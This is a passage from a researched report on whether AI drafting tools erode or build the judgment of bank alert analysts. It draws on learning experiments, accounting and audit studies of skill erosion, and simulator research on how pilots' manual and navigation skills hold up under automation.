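The last row is the most encouraging for a bank, because those programmers received finished work and then questioned it until they understood it, but there were only two of them. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, so careful use seems to have preserved learning without adding much to it. The people who kept asking for repairs were the slowest and learned least. They resemble an analyst who doubts a draft and asks the agent to check it again.

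Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. So requiring analysts to reword a draft before approving it would probably also teach them little about the customer.

The programmers weren't assigned to these patterns, though, and those who asked good questions may have been people who would have learned well anyway. The second trial by Liu and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be. Of the participants with AI, 61 per cent said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who said they had used it for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, and the 12 per cent who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent. The control group, which had no AI, solved 77 per cent. Ignoring an AI can hardly make anyone better at fractions, so the participants who didn't use it must have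 been more able or more determined to begin with, even though three easy pretest problems hadn't shown it. The same kind of difference could explain why participants who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

The school trial gives better evidence that the form of help matters, because pupils did not choose their tutor. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the hints and the teachers' input, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

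Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at what people do before they ask for help. Their 124 participants, all graduates, solved puzzles by arranging six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. One group had no AI in the middle phase. Participants in the other two could click a button that revealed the correct position of one random object. Each click deducted 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other, and a solved puzzle earned one point. The "AI" was simulated and always right.

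All three groups got faster with practice, measured by correctly placed objects per minute. The rate rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. One would expect this order if help displaces learning, but the evidence for a difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is weak (p below 0.10 on a one-sided test). Accuracy in the final phase was similar in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

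Wu and colleagues then calculated each person's "solo share", the proportion of time spent on a puzzle before first asking for help. They used accuracy and speed to estimate each person's underlying ability before and after the AI phase, and modelled the change between the two. With ability and solo share in standardised units, the estimate is roughly:

change in ability = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × solo share

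Weaker starters improved more, as they had more room to improve. The number of times people asked for help had no visible relation to how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of the 20 minutes working independently improved more, although the plausible range for that coefficient, 0.002 to 0.246, only just excludes zero. In the model, one extra minute of independent work is associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy afterwards and 2.5 per cent faster answers. Wu and colleagues treat this as an association because they randomised the price of help, not the share of time spent working independently.

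If the association is causal, it counts against the usual drafting workflow. The participants could think for as long as they liked before pressing the button, but the agent finishes its draft before the analyst opens the case. Her solo share is therefore zero unless she ignores the draft and starts with the records.

The study also found that performance with AI was a misleading guide to later performance without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted final scores from the middle phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't.

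### Experiments in which AI help taught people

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which has not yet been peer reviewed. In its first experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as cutting words and making a text easy to navigate. One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles, another rewrote it alone, and a third did no practice. All three groups then rewrote a different letter without AI.

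People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), while spending slightly less time and typing about a quarter as much. The advantage remained a day later (d = 0.41). Most of the 150 outsiders the team asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

Another of the experiments, with 2,003 people, is directly relevant to reviewing drafts. In the practice phase, one group did no writing and only looked at a letter that the AI had improved, which they couldn't edit. On the later unaided test, they beat the people who had practised alone (d = 0.37) and did as well as those who had used the AI tool themselves. The benefit again lasted at least a day.

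For cover letters, at least, looking at one finished letter helped more than several minutes of trying to write one. This contradicts the intuitive claim in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) that seeing the product of skilled work cannot substitute for doing the work, just as nobody learns to paint by looking at finished paintings. That paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own.

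The letters may have been an easy case. The raters scored them on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied, so each example demonstrated the marking scheme. The advantage was smaller when other raters chose which applicant they would rather interview. They chose people who had practised with AI in 54 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for people who had practised alone. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because a day later people who had done so did no better than people who hadn't practised.

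Lira and colleagues ran a further experiment with 2,997 people to test AI against a more useful alternative, personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The people who practiced with AI still scored slightly higher on writing (d = 0.20), though the two groups' letters were equally likely to win a hypothetical interview. The benefit of AI practice therefore doesn't come only from comparing it with a weak alternative.

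In a smaller mathematics study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on problems in four subject areas with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17 per cent, and those with no help by 1.85 per cent. The difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' was not statistically significant. The Turkish trial therefore does not show that AI help harms the learning of mathematics in general.

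*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers on the job. An AI assistant raised their productivity by about 15 per cent on average, and by more among the less experienced. According to ZNetwork's *The Other Thing Work Produces*, workers who had already used the assistant kept some of their improvement during software outages, which suggests that they had absorbed some of its methods.

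An outage is a less controlled test than an exam. The study also measured productivity, which is narrower than judgment, since a support agent can resolve more problems per hour by remembering a few good replies. Still, this is the only study of the group that observed employees doing their normal jobs, and its result is mildly positive.

### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied all the likely causes at once, so any explanation of why studies disagree is partly guesswork. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable effect of discipline, type of task or length of intervention that might explain the disagreement. The details of the experiments are more informative than broad labels such as "mathematics" or "writing", which probably capture little of what matters.

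The effect on learning seems to depend largely on what the learner still had to do. Pupils with GPT Tutor still had to solve the problem, and the harm mostly went away. The programmers who delegated everything scored badly, unlike those who fixed their own errors. Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice between helping a learner and holding back. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies the term to AI that intervenes too readily. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a trial of feedback meant to make people copy fewer answers.

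But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who only read a cover letter also learned. The letter was unusually informative, since everything that makes a cover letter good is visible on the page, and a reader who has just had a lesson on brevity can see exactly what the AI cut. Lira and colleagues point out that the answer to a mathematics or programming problem, by contrast, often doesn't show how to reach it. A participant who copies "13/24" from a sidebar, unlike one who studies a worked example, learns nothing about common denominators.

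A case narrative falls somewhere between the two. Its structure, tone and level of detail are all visible on the page, so analysts may well learn to write good narratives by reading good drafts. The investigation behind it is only partly visible. For instance, nobody could have learned from the tile importer's draft to look for rent. A bank's analysts could therefore become better writers without becoming better investigators, and a quality check that scores the writing would not detect this.

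Feedback also differed between the experiments, which complicates the case against drafts. Code that contains an error usually fails when the programmer runs it. Liu and colleagues showed the correct solution after each wrong answer, and Wu and colleagues told participants how many objects they had placed correctly. In all of these experiments, people who worked alone soon found out about their mistakes, and they learned more than people who had help. People who practised writing cover letters alone received only one AI-generated suggestion, after the practice, and they learned almost nothing.

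Unaided alert work probably lies between the two experiments, and closer to the programming one where the records are good. First-level work gives little feedback, as the previous section explained, so an analyst who investigates without a draft may be less like the programmer with a failing program and more like the person rewriting a cover letter alone. In that case, taking the work away from her does less harm than the programming experiment suggests, and a good draft could even be an improvement. But she can get some feedback from the records. Looking up the tile importer's senders, for example, would show her within minutes that "trade customers" was a poor explanation.

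The timing of the tests explains less of why the results differ. Most of the researchers who found harm tested people straight after practice, but Lira and colleagues found a benefit both straight away and the next day. Timing matters more for judging how reliable the findings of harm are. An immediate test may pick up a temporary reluctance to work without help, which would overstate the harm. It may also miss some of the benefit of hard practice, which often shows up in what people retain later.

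The table lists each form of help with its nearest equivalent in alert work. The results compare people who had the help with people who didn't, except for the support agents, who are compared with their own earlier performance.

| Form of help | What the learner still did | Unaided result | Nearest equivalent in alert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a sidebar (Liu and colleagues) | Decided whether to ask, and entered an answer | Worse, d = 0.20 to 0.45 | Approving a correct draft |
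| GPT Base (Bastani and colleagues) | Decided what to ask | 17% lower | Asking the agent whether to close the alert |
| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Solved the problem using hints | Most of the harm gone | An agent that suggests checks and leaves the narrative to the analyst |
| Chat assistant (Shen and Tamkin) | Anything from pasting code to fixing every error | Worse, d = 0.74 | Approving some drafts and questioning others |
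| Cheap single clues (Wu and colleagues) | Worked out the rest of the puzzle | As accurate, but slower | Opening the agent's findings one at a time |
| Finished example (Lira and colleagues) | Read it, after a lesson | Better, d = 0.37 | Reading a sound narrative after training |
| AI rewriting tool (Lira and colleagues) | Edited the result, after a lesson | Better, d = 0.34 to 0.38 | Editing a sound draft after training |
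| Support assistant (ZNetwork) | Dealt with the customer | Some gains kept | An agent that suggests questions while the analyst speaks to the customer |

### How close this comes to approving drafts

Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest to the investigators' situation. The participants were working adults who had to learn something new to finish a job under time pressure. The AI could do the whole job for them, and the quiz tested whether they could find errors. Lira and colleagues' example-only group is closer in one respect, because its members received finished work they hadn't requested. But their follow-up test was another writing task, which didn't test whether they could spot a letter that was well written but wrong.

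The programming study differs from a bank's workflow in two ways. Its assistant responded only when asked, whereas a drafting agent works more autonomously. Shen and Tamkin argue that more autonomous tools would probably harm learning more because they require even less of the user. More than half of the programmers also had at least seven years of coding experience, so learning one library was more like a senior investigator handling a new type of customer than a recruit handling her first customer. The experiment doesn't show whether AI help would harm a recruit's learning more, because she has less to build on, or less, because she needs examples more.

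Participants in all of the controlled trials used the AI only briefly. Most had between a few minutes and an hour with it, and the Turkish pupils had four sessions. An analyst who approves 20 drafts a day approves more than 4,000 a year. Small losses could add up, or she could learn enough from the drafts and from colleagues to make up for a slow start. The support agents used their assistant for longer, but their work during its outages doesn't show whether they could recognise a case it had misunderstood.

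The trials also provide almost no evidence about rare errors. The AI was always right in the logic puzzles, and the assistants in the fraction and programming trials could supply correct answers on request. This design made sense for isolating the effect of having help, but it meant that the researchers couldn't observe mis-skilling or measure a catch rate. If one draft in 50 is materially wrong, a reviewer reads 49 sound drafts for each bad one. That is a much harder test than even the debugging questions, where participants knew there was something to find.

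Finally, the participants had very little at stake. The programmers received $150 whatever they scored, and a participant who skipped a fraction lost nothing. A bank analyst who wrongly closes an alert may help a criminal keep the money, and could lose her job if someone finds out. Fear of that might make her read drafts more carefully than these participants did. It might also make her more inclined to accept the agent's recommendation, since a mistake she shares with the bank's own system is easier to defend than one she made alone.

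## Evidence from accounting and audit

Accountants and auditors have worked for decades with software that does part of their thinking, so their professions offer evidence about long-term use. Their work also resembles an investigator's. An auditor examines a company's records, applies general rules to particular facts, looks for anything that doesn't fit, documents the evidence for a conclusion and signs it. Juniors do much of the detailed checking and seniors review it. An auditor who misses a fraud may not hear about it for years, if ever, much like an analyst who wrongly closes an alert.

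### Seven years with the fixed-asset software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of skill loss in an office. The researchers studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. One of its units kept the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment.

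Part of the job was to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery, and the value they lost each year. Tax law in the firm's country treats this depreciation differently from the accounting rules. Suppose a machine cost €100,000, and the accounts write off €10,000 a year while the tax return claims €25,000 a year. After three years the two records differ by €45,000, and someone has to be able to explain the difference. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learned the work by doing it.

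In 2008 AccComp bought a program that the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered each asset's cost and chose a depreciation method. The program did the calculations, produced a report laid out like the tax office's form, and supplied answers to questions the office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. FAMSyst had little in common with a language model, but like a drafting agent it produced a finished document for which a person was responsible.

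Over the next seven years, the accountants gave up most of their part in the work. They no longer followed the calculations, although they could press F1 for an explanation. One accountant, Amy (all names are pseudonyms), recalled tuning out during internal training because the software handled the rules. They also sent reports to the tax office without checking them, and when the office asked a question, Mary pasted in the program's suggested reply.

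The loss of skill went unnoticed because the reports were correct. Queries from the tax office became rare, and the accountants had more time for other work. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, told the researchers that she saw no danger because the program worked. Managers had foreseen some risk and appointed a "key user", an accountant who attended outside courses and taught the others. They encouraged the other accountants to take outside courses but did not require it, and they never assessed what anyone knew.

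In 2015 senior managers at AccComp decided to move everything onto one accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the key user left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had been allocating the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The previous software, FAMSyst, had always done this, and Amy said they had hardly known it needed doing. AccComp had to bring in the vendor's consultants to trace the differences and correct the reports.

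The unit's director, Carol, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. An MLRO who asks why the tile importer's nine senders count as trade customers could get a similar answer.

AccComp's staff relearned the work by reconstructing the retired program's old calculations, reading the law and solving example cases together. Managers made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 skills were clearly improving. The loss was at least partly reversible, but the accountants could learn from reliable old reports, and the tax office noticed mistakes. A bank that tried to relearn investigation from its AI agent's old drafts would have less reason to trust them.

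Sue had known the work well and forgot much of it, which is deskilling. Amy and Mary, who joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived, were examples of never-skilling. They could handle standard cases but had little reason to master the difficult ones, even though they were legally responsible for many clients' records.

### How the loss fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal loop diagram, which maps how each part of a situation increases or reduces the others. It has four loops:

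- A burdensome task makes people pay attention. They gain skill, and the task becomes less of a burden.
- A burdensome task also makes people hand it over to software, which relieves them at once but teaches them nothing.
- People who rely on the software grow complacent and pay less attention. Their skill declines, so the task would be harder to do by hand, and they rely on the software more.
- Reliance improves the firm's results. Managers see no problem and don't enforce training, so staff pay even less attention.

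The diagram adapts a pattern that management theorists call "shifting the burden", as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping more. Software gives relief immediately, but building skill takes months.

FAMSyst's explanations may have made matters worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that accountants felt safe relying on the program partly because they could look up its reasoning, though they seldom did. The source links in FIS's product could have the same effect on analysts, who may feel less need to open a record because they know they can.

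These loops are the researchers' interpretation of 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at AccComp. Only four employees had lost skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants' knowledge before or after, so the findings depend on what they remembered, and the researchers can't say when during the seven years the skill was lost. The study is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a bank's human check might weaken.

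The researchers were studying automation more generally and turned to skill loss because it had already happened at AccComp. The case is good evidence that competent professionals can lose a skill without noticing, but it can't show how often this happens, because the researchers would have had no skill loss to study at an office where everyone had kept up their knowledge.

FAMSyst saved AccComp time and produced correct reports for seven years, and the loss of skill caused no visible problems until managers withdrew the software. One could therefore argue that AccComp's mistake was withdrawing it. That argument would not apply to a bank whose agent sometimes misjudges a customer, because bad drafts would get through while the system was still running, and no tax office would ask about them.

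### The theory of technology dominance

Two accounting researchers, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, predicted much of this in 1998 in their theory of technology dominance. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) restate and expand the theory in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*. They define reliance as taking a system's workings and output into account in one's own decision, to a greater or lesser degree. The theory explains reliance by the user's experience, the complexity of the task, the user's familiarity with the system, and how closely the system's reasoning matches the way the user thinks an expert would reason.

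According to the theory, among people with little or moderate experience, the least experienced rely most on a system. Experienced people rely on a system mainly when the task is complex, they know the system, and its reasoning seems right to them. People may rely less on complex systems. In a dissertation based on over 4,900 transactions at one organisation, Williams found that people relied less on a decision aid when its embedded agent was more complex.

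Dominance, in which the system drives the decision, requires reliance but doesn't always follow from it. Novices are most vulnerable to dominance because they often can't tell whether an expert system's answer is reasonable. With older systems, they also had to gather and interpret the facts they entered, so their mistakes could lead to bad advice. A drafting agent removes much of that risk by collecting the records itself, but a junior analyst still has to judge its answer.

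Sutton and colleagues cite an experiment with insolvency professionals, published by Arnold and others in 2004. Novices overreacted to a system's advice and became more biased, while experts used it to reduce their existing biases. This suggests that an AI agent could improve a senior investigator's decisions but worsen a junior's, at least in the short run.

The theory predicts long-run deskilling in experts and never-skilling in novices, and the 2022 extension tries to explain how both happen. Experts recognise patterns of relationships, such as the one linking a company's turnover to its rent and payroll, whereas novices tend to notice surface features, such as the word "importer". When a system leads novices through a task, they can concentrate on finishing it, so they finish quickly and come to think they know more than they do. Experts who are allowed to let the system decide will do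 so more and more often, especially under time pressure, until they are closer to novices and prone to the same errors.

The extension also predicts that novices will learn more from a system designed to show them these patterns. For instance, an agent could write that a tile business of this size should have rent and payroll expenses and that the account shows neither.

Arnold and Sutton also predicted that a profession's knowledge would stop growing if most of its members relied on such systems for long enough. Sutton and colleagues concede that this is hard to test. Such a halt would be serious in financial crime, because launderers change their methods and someone has to spot the new ones.

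Support for the extension is uneven. Part of its account of novices comes from research on internet search, including a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow and others on the "Google effect", the idea that people remember where to find information instead of the information itself. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce one of that paper's experiments. Sutton and colleagues also assume that findings about search engines apply to professional systems. This is plausible but needs evidence from professionals.

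### What auditors know without their systems

Large audit firms give their staff support systems containing the firm's methods, templates and guidance. Some are restrictive, taking the auditor through set steps, while others give the auditor more choice. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, developed a definition of restrictiveness from the systems of five international firms.

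Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three major international firms to list, without using their firm's system, the key business risks common to clients in an industry they knew well. Auditors whose usual system gave them little decision support listed more of the relevant risks. According to Sutton and colleagues, the participants were audit seniors, and those from firms with highly restrictive systems did significantly worse.

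Few studies come as close as this one to measuring how well people work without a system after years of using it. The task is also relevant, because an analyst who can list what tends to go wrong with importers is more likely to notice what a draft leaves out.

Dowling and colleagues call their study exploratory and its evidence preliminary. The auditors came from only three firms, and differences in the firms' recruitment, training and clients could also affect what their auditors know. A firm may even choose a restrictive system because it worries about its juniors' knowledge, in which case the weak knowledge came first. Listing risks from memory is also a narrow test, since auditors used to prompts may be poor at recall and still recognise a risk in a client's books.

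A 2008 experiment by McCall and others, summarised by Sutton and colleagues, compared two groups of management accountants rather than different firms. One group learned with a computerised knowledge system that made information easy to find, and the other searched printed materials. The computer group did better on projects while learning. Several weeks later, with no materials to consult, it had retained significantly less and performed worse. A temporary reluctance to work without help, which may explain part of the drop in the fraction trials, would probably have worn off by then. But both groups had to work out their own answers, so the experiment tested the effect of easier searching rather than of being given finished drafts.

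Seow's 2011 experiment is closer to the problem of reviewing drafts. Participants assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent error and fraud. Some used a system that made them respond to each control on a list, while others had a similar list but could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Those who had to respond to each control were more likely to miss weaknesses that were not on the list. This was an immediate effect on attention, and the experiment did not measure loss of skill. Still, a reviewer who checks only what a draft mentions could make the same kind of mistake.

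Interviews with auditors suggest a longer-term loss as well. Axelsen planned to test the theory by interviewing senior auditors, and had completed 59 interviews by April 2011 (*The Effects Of Continued Use Of Intelligent Decision Aids Upon Auditor Knowledge*, 2011). *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012) reported the findings. Auditors seemed to know less the longer they had used a decision aid, the more they depended on it, and the more routine, time-consuming work it did for them. The last finding is a concern for banks because they most want to hand over routine work.

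Junior auditors give mixed accounts of their own skill. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, studied a system that a Big Four audit firm had built in response to stricter regulation. Sutton and colleagues report that the firm's juniors thought they were better auditors than their predecessors, while more experienced staff doubted that the juniors could manage without the system. These doubts are weak evidence, because experienced people in most trades say something similar about newcomers. But junior auditors whom Stensjö interviewed for a 2020 study admitted, with little to gain by doing so, that they didn't really understand the automated tasks they were completing.

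### Juniors who use newer AI

Most of the audit systems in these studies guided or prompted the auditor, who still had to reach a conclusion. FAMSyst produced the final document, but its figures usually had a correct answer. A drafting agent writes both the conclusion and the argument for it, in a field where the right answer often never becomes known. The theory implies that novices should learn less from such an agent because it leaves them less to do. They might also learn more, since a language model can explain a case and answer questions about it, which a checklist can't.

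No published study seems to have tested what junior auditors or accountants can do unaided after a year or more of using generative AI, so neither a loss of skill nor a learning gain has been measured directly. Even recent warnings rely on examples from older software. *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025) reports experts' fears that AI is eroding expertise, and one of its main examples is the older program AccComp.

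*AI Use in Auditing* (2025), a qualitative study based on the theory of technology dominance, found that audit firms were prepared to control where staff use AI tools, make the tools' workings visible, train early-career auditors and match each tool to its user's skills. These plans are sensible, but the study did not test whether juniors who work under them still learn to audit. AccComp also had software that could explain its calculations, internal training and a colleague responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge current.

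## Evidence from aviation

Airlines automated much of a skilled job decades before banks did, and researchers have used simulators to test what pilots can still do without the automation. Much of the theory behind these tests comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

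Taking over from automation demands more skill than routine operation, because by then something has probably gone wrong. But an operator who only monitors gets no practice, so even an experienced one may no longer be skilled after a few years. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills, a problem close to what is now called never-skilling.

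Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because laboratory studies had shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

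In her paper, Bainbridge supports her argument with examples and other people's studies but doesn't measure how much skill anyone loses. The simulator studies were attempts to measure that loss.

### Taking the automation away

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 hours of flying. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying a NASA simulator of the same aircraft into an airport most of them didn't know. The co-pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

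The researchers varied how much automation the pilots had. In one condition, every system was on. In a second, the pilots steered by hand but kept the autothrottle and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. In a third, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. The navigation test also took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and moves from one leg to the next automatically. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, keep track of their position and reset the equipment at each point. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

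The table gives some of the results. A missed approach is the procedure for abandoning a landing and climbing away.

| What the pilot had to do | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during the arrival, flying from basic instruments | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Hold the assigned altitude during the arrival, flying from basic instruments | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
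| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Find the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the approach's minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading for the missed approach | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Compare a faulty altimeter with the others | 5 of 16 pilots didn't |
| Compare a faulty heading indicator with the others | 6 of 16 pilots didn't |

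The pilots' hand-flying skills remained fairly good, although only two of the pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. In one phase, the missed approach, pilots did worse with partial automation than with none. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 attempts when using the flight director and autothrottle, compared with 2 of 32 when flying from the basic instruments.

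The pilots did much worse at navigation. They could still work the old equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, but they made errors because they stopped checking the chart, tracking their position and planning what to do next. Four of them read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping an up-to-date mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

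When the instruments failed, almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. All five who didn't compare the altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off at least four times. Those who said they practised odd instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

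Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. The navigation tasks may also be harder than holding a course. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that helps with both problems, because it had a starting point to compare with and found the same split. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to proficiency and testing them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

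### Pilots who kept following the flight

The 747 pilots had kept flying, so their case differs from four months of idleness. Airlines expect a crew to keep track of what the automation does. When the flight management computer calculates where to begin the descent, for example, the crew should do a rough calculation of their own, which keeps them practising the mental part of the job.

Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they had to navigate by beacon. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often in the airspeed test (0.76).

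Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight and that their skills had faded as a result. This fits the data, but so does the possibility that tiredness or lower ability made some pilots both daydream more and navigate worse. With only 16 pilots, the measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

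If the explanation is right, supervising a machine doesn't have to erode skill. Investigators still practise if they read the importer's draft while asking what a tile business should be paying for, but not if they only check that it reads well. Casner and colleagues doubt, however, whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

### Recent practice and total experience

Other researchers have found more damage to hand-flying skills. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), the largest of these studies, compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. A European airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 pilots, who each flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator without the autopilot or flight director. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, and long-haul pilots only two to four.

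Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct flight path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. The four groups compared included captains from both fleets. Short-haul captains averaged over 11,000 hours, so regular landing practice wasn't just a sign that a pilot was young and fresh from training.

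*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) measured the gap between 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, a smaller group that probably included many of the same people. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went outside the limits that a pilot must keep to in a licence test. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large as the first officers', both sideways and vertically.

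The two fleets flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the much heavier A340, which weakens the comparison even though Airbus designed them to handle alike. The pilots may also have differed in style. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) examined how the 126 pilots had steered and found that long-haul pilots more often held a smooth path and left small sideways errors uncorrected. Some of their inaccuracy may therefore have been a choice to work less hard.

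In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 pilots who all flew Boeing 737s for one airline, which avoided comparing pilots of different aircraft. They flew an approach by hand with one engine shut down and then abandoned the landing. Total flying hours had no significant relation to any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44 after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so a few of his weaker correlations probably arose by chance. Pilots could choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who did so often may already have been better at flying by hand.

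These results disagree with Casner's. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) sharpens the disagreement, because its 30 airline pilots performed below licence standard in basic instrument manoeuvres. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the conflict. Casner counted an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 300 feet or 10 knots, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. The European researchers recorded small deviations continuously, so they would have detected rustiness too slight to exceed Casner's limits. Another possible reason is that Casner's pilots were volunteers, and pilots who doubt their own flying may be less likely to volunteer.

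The two groups don't contradict each other about thinking skills, because one of them didn't test navigation and diagnosis separately. Ebbatson's interviews with expert pilots suggest that manual and thinking skills overlap. The pilots said they fly smoothly by predicting what the aircraft will do next, so a pilot who loses that mental model could seem clumsy at the controls.

### Air France 447

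On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent disaster that indicates a lack of manual flying skill. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, describes a more complicated failure.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain was on his rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but neither co-pilot recognised the stall, nor did the captain when he came back. The aircraft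 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The displays made the stall harder to recognise. No instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and restarted when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The flight director also disappeared and came back several times, and may have encouraged him to keep the nose up.

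The investigators also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They wouldn't have learned to do so on ordinary flights either, because autopilots normally fly the cruise. This part of the accident therefore looks more like a failure to acquire skills (never-skilling) than a loss of them (deskilling). Nobody had previously measured the co-pilots' general flying ability, so it is impossible to say how much it had faded.

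One crash is also weak evidence of how well pilots in general cope. Ebbatson describes an incident the year before in which a computer fault pushed another A330 into a sudden dive. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying.

### What airlines and regulators require

American and European rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator can count. Recency rules for pilots in general vary with the type of skill. According to Casner and colleagues, an American pilot may still fly in good visibility without passengers after almost two years of not flying, but may no longer fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

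The 90-day rule is easy to meet. The long-haul first officers in *Flying the Needles* averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, so a typical member of the group would have made more than enough. The long-haul pilots still flew less accurately than the short-haul ones. A landing also counts if the pilot leaves the autopilot on for most of the approach. The rule ensures that pilots still handle the aircraft near the ground, but it doesn't require them to track their position or work out which instrument is wrong.

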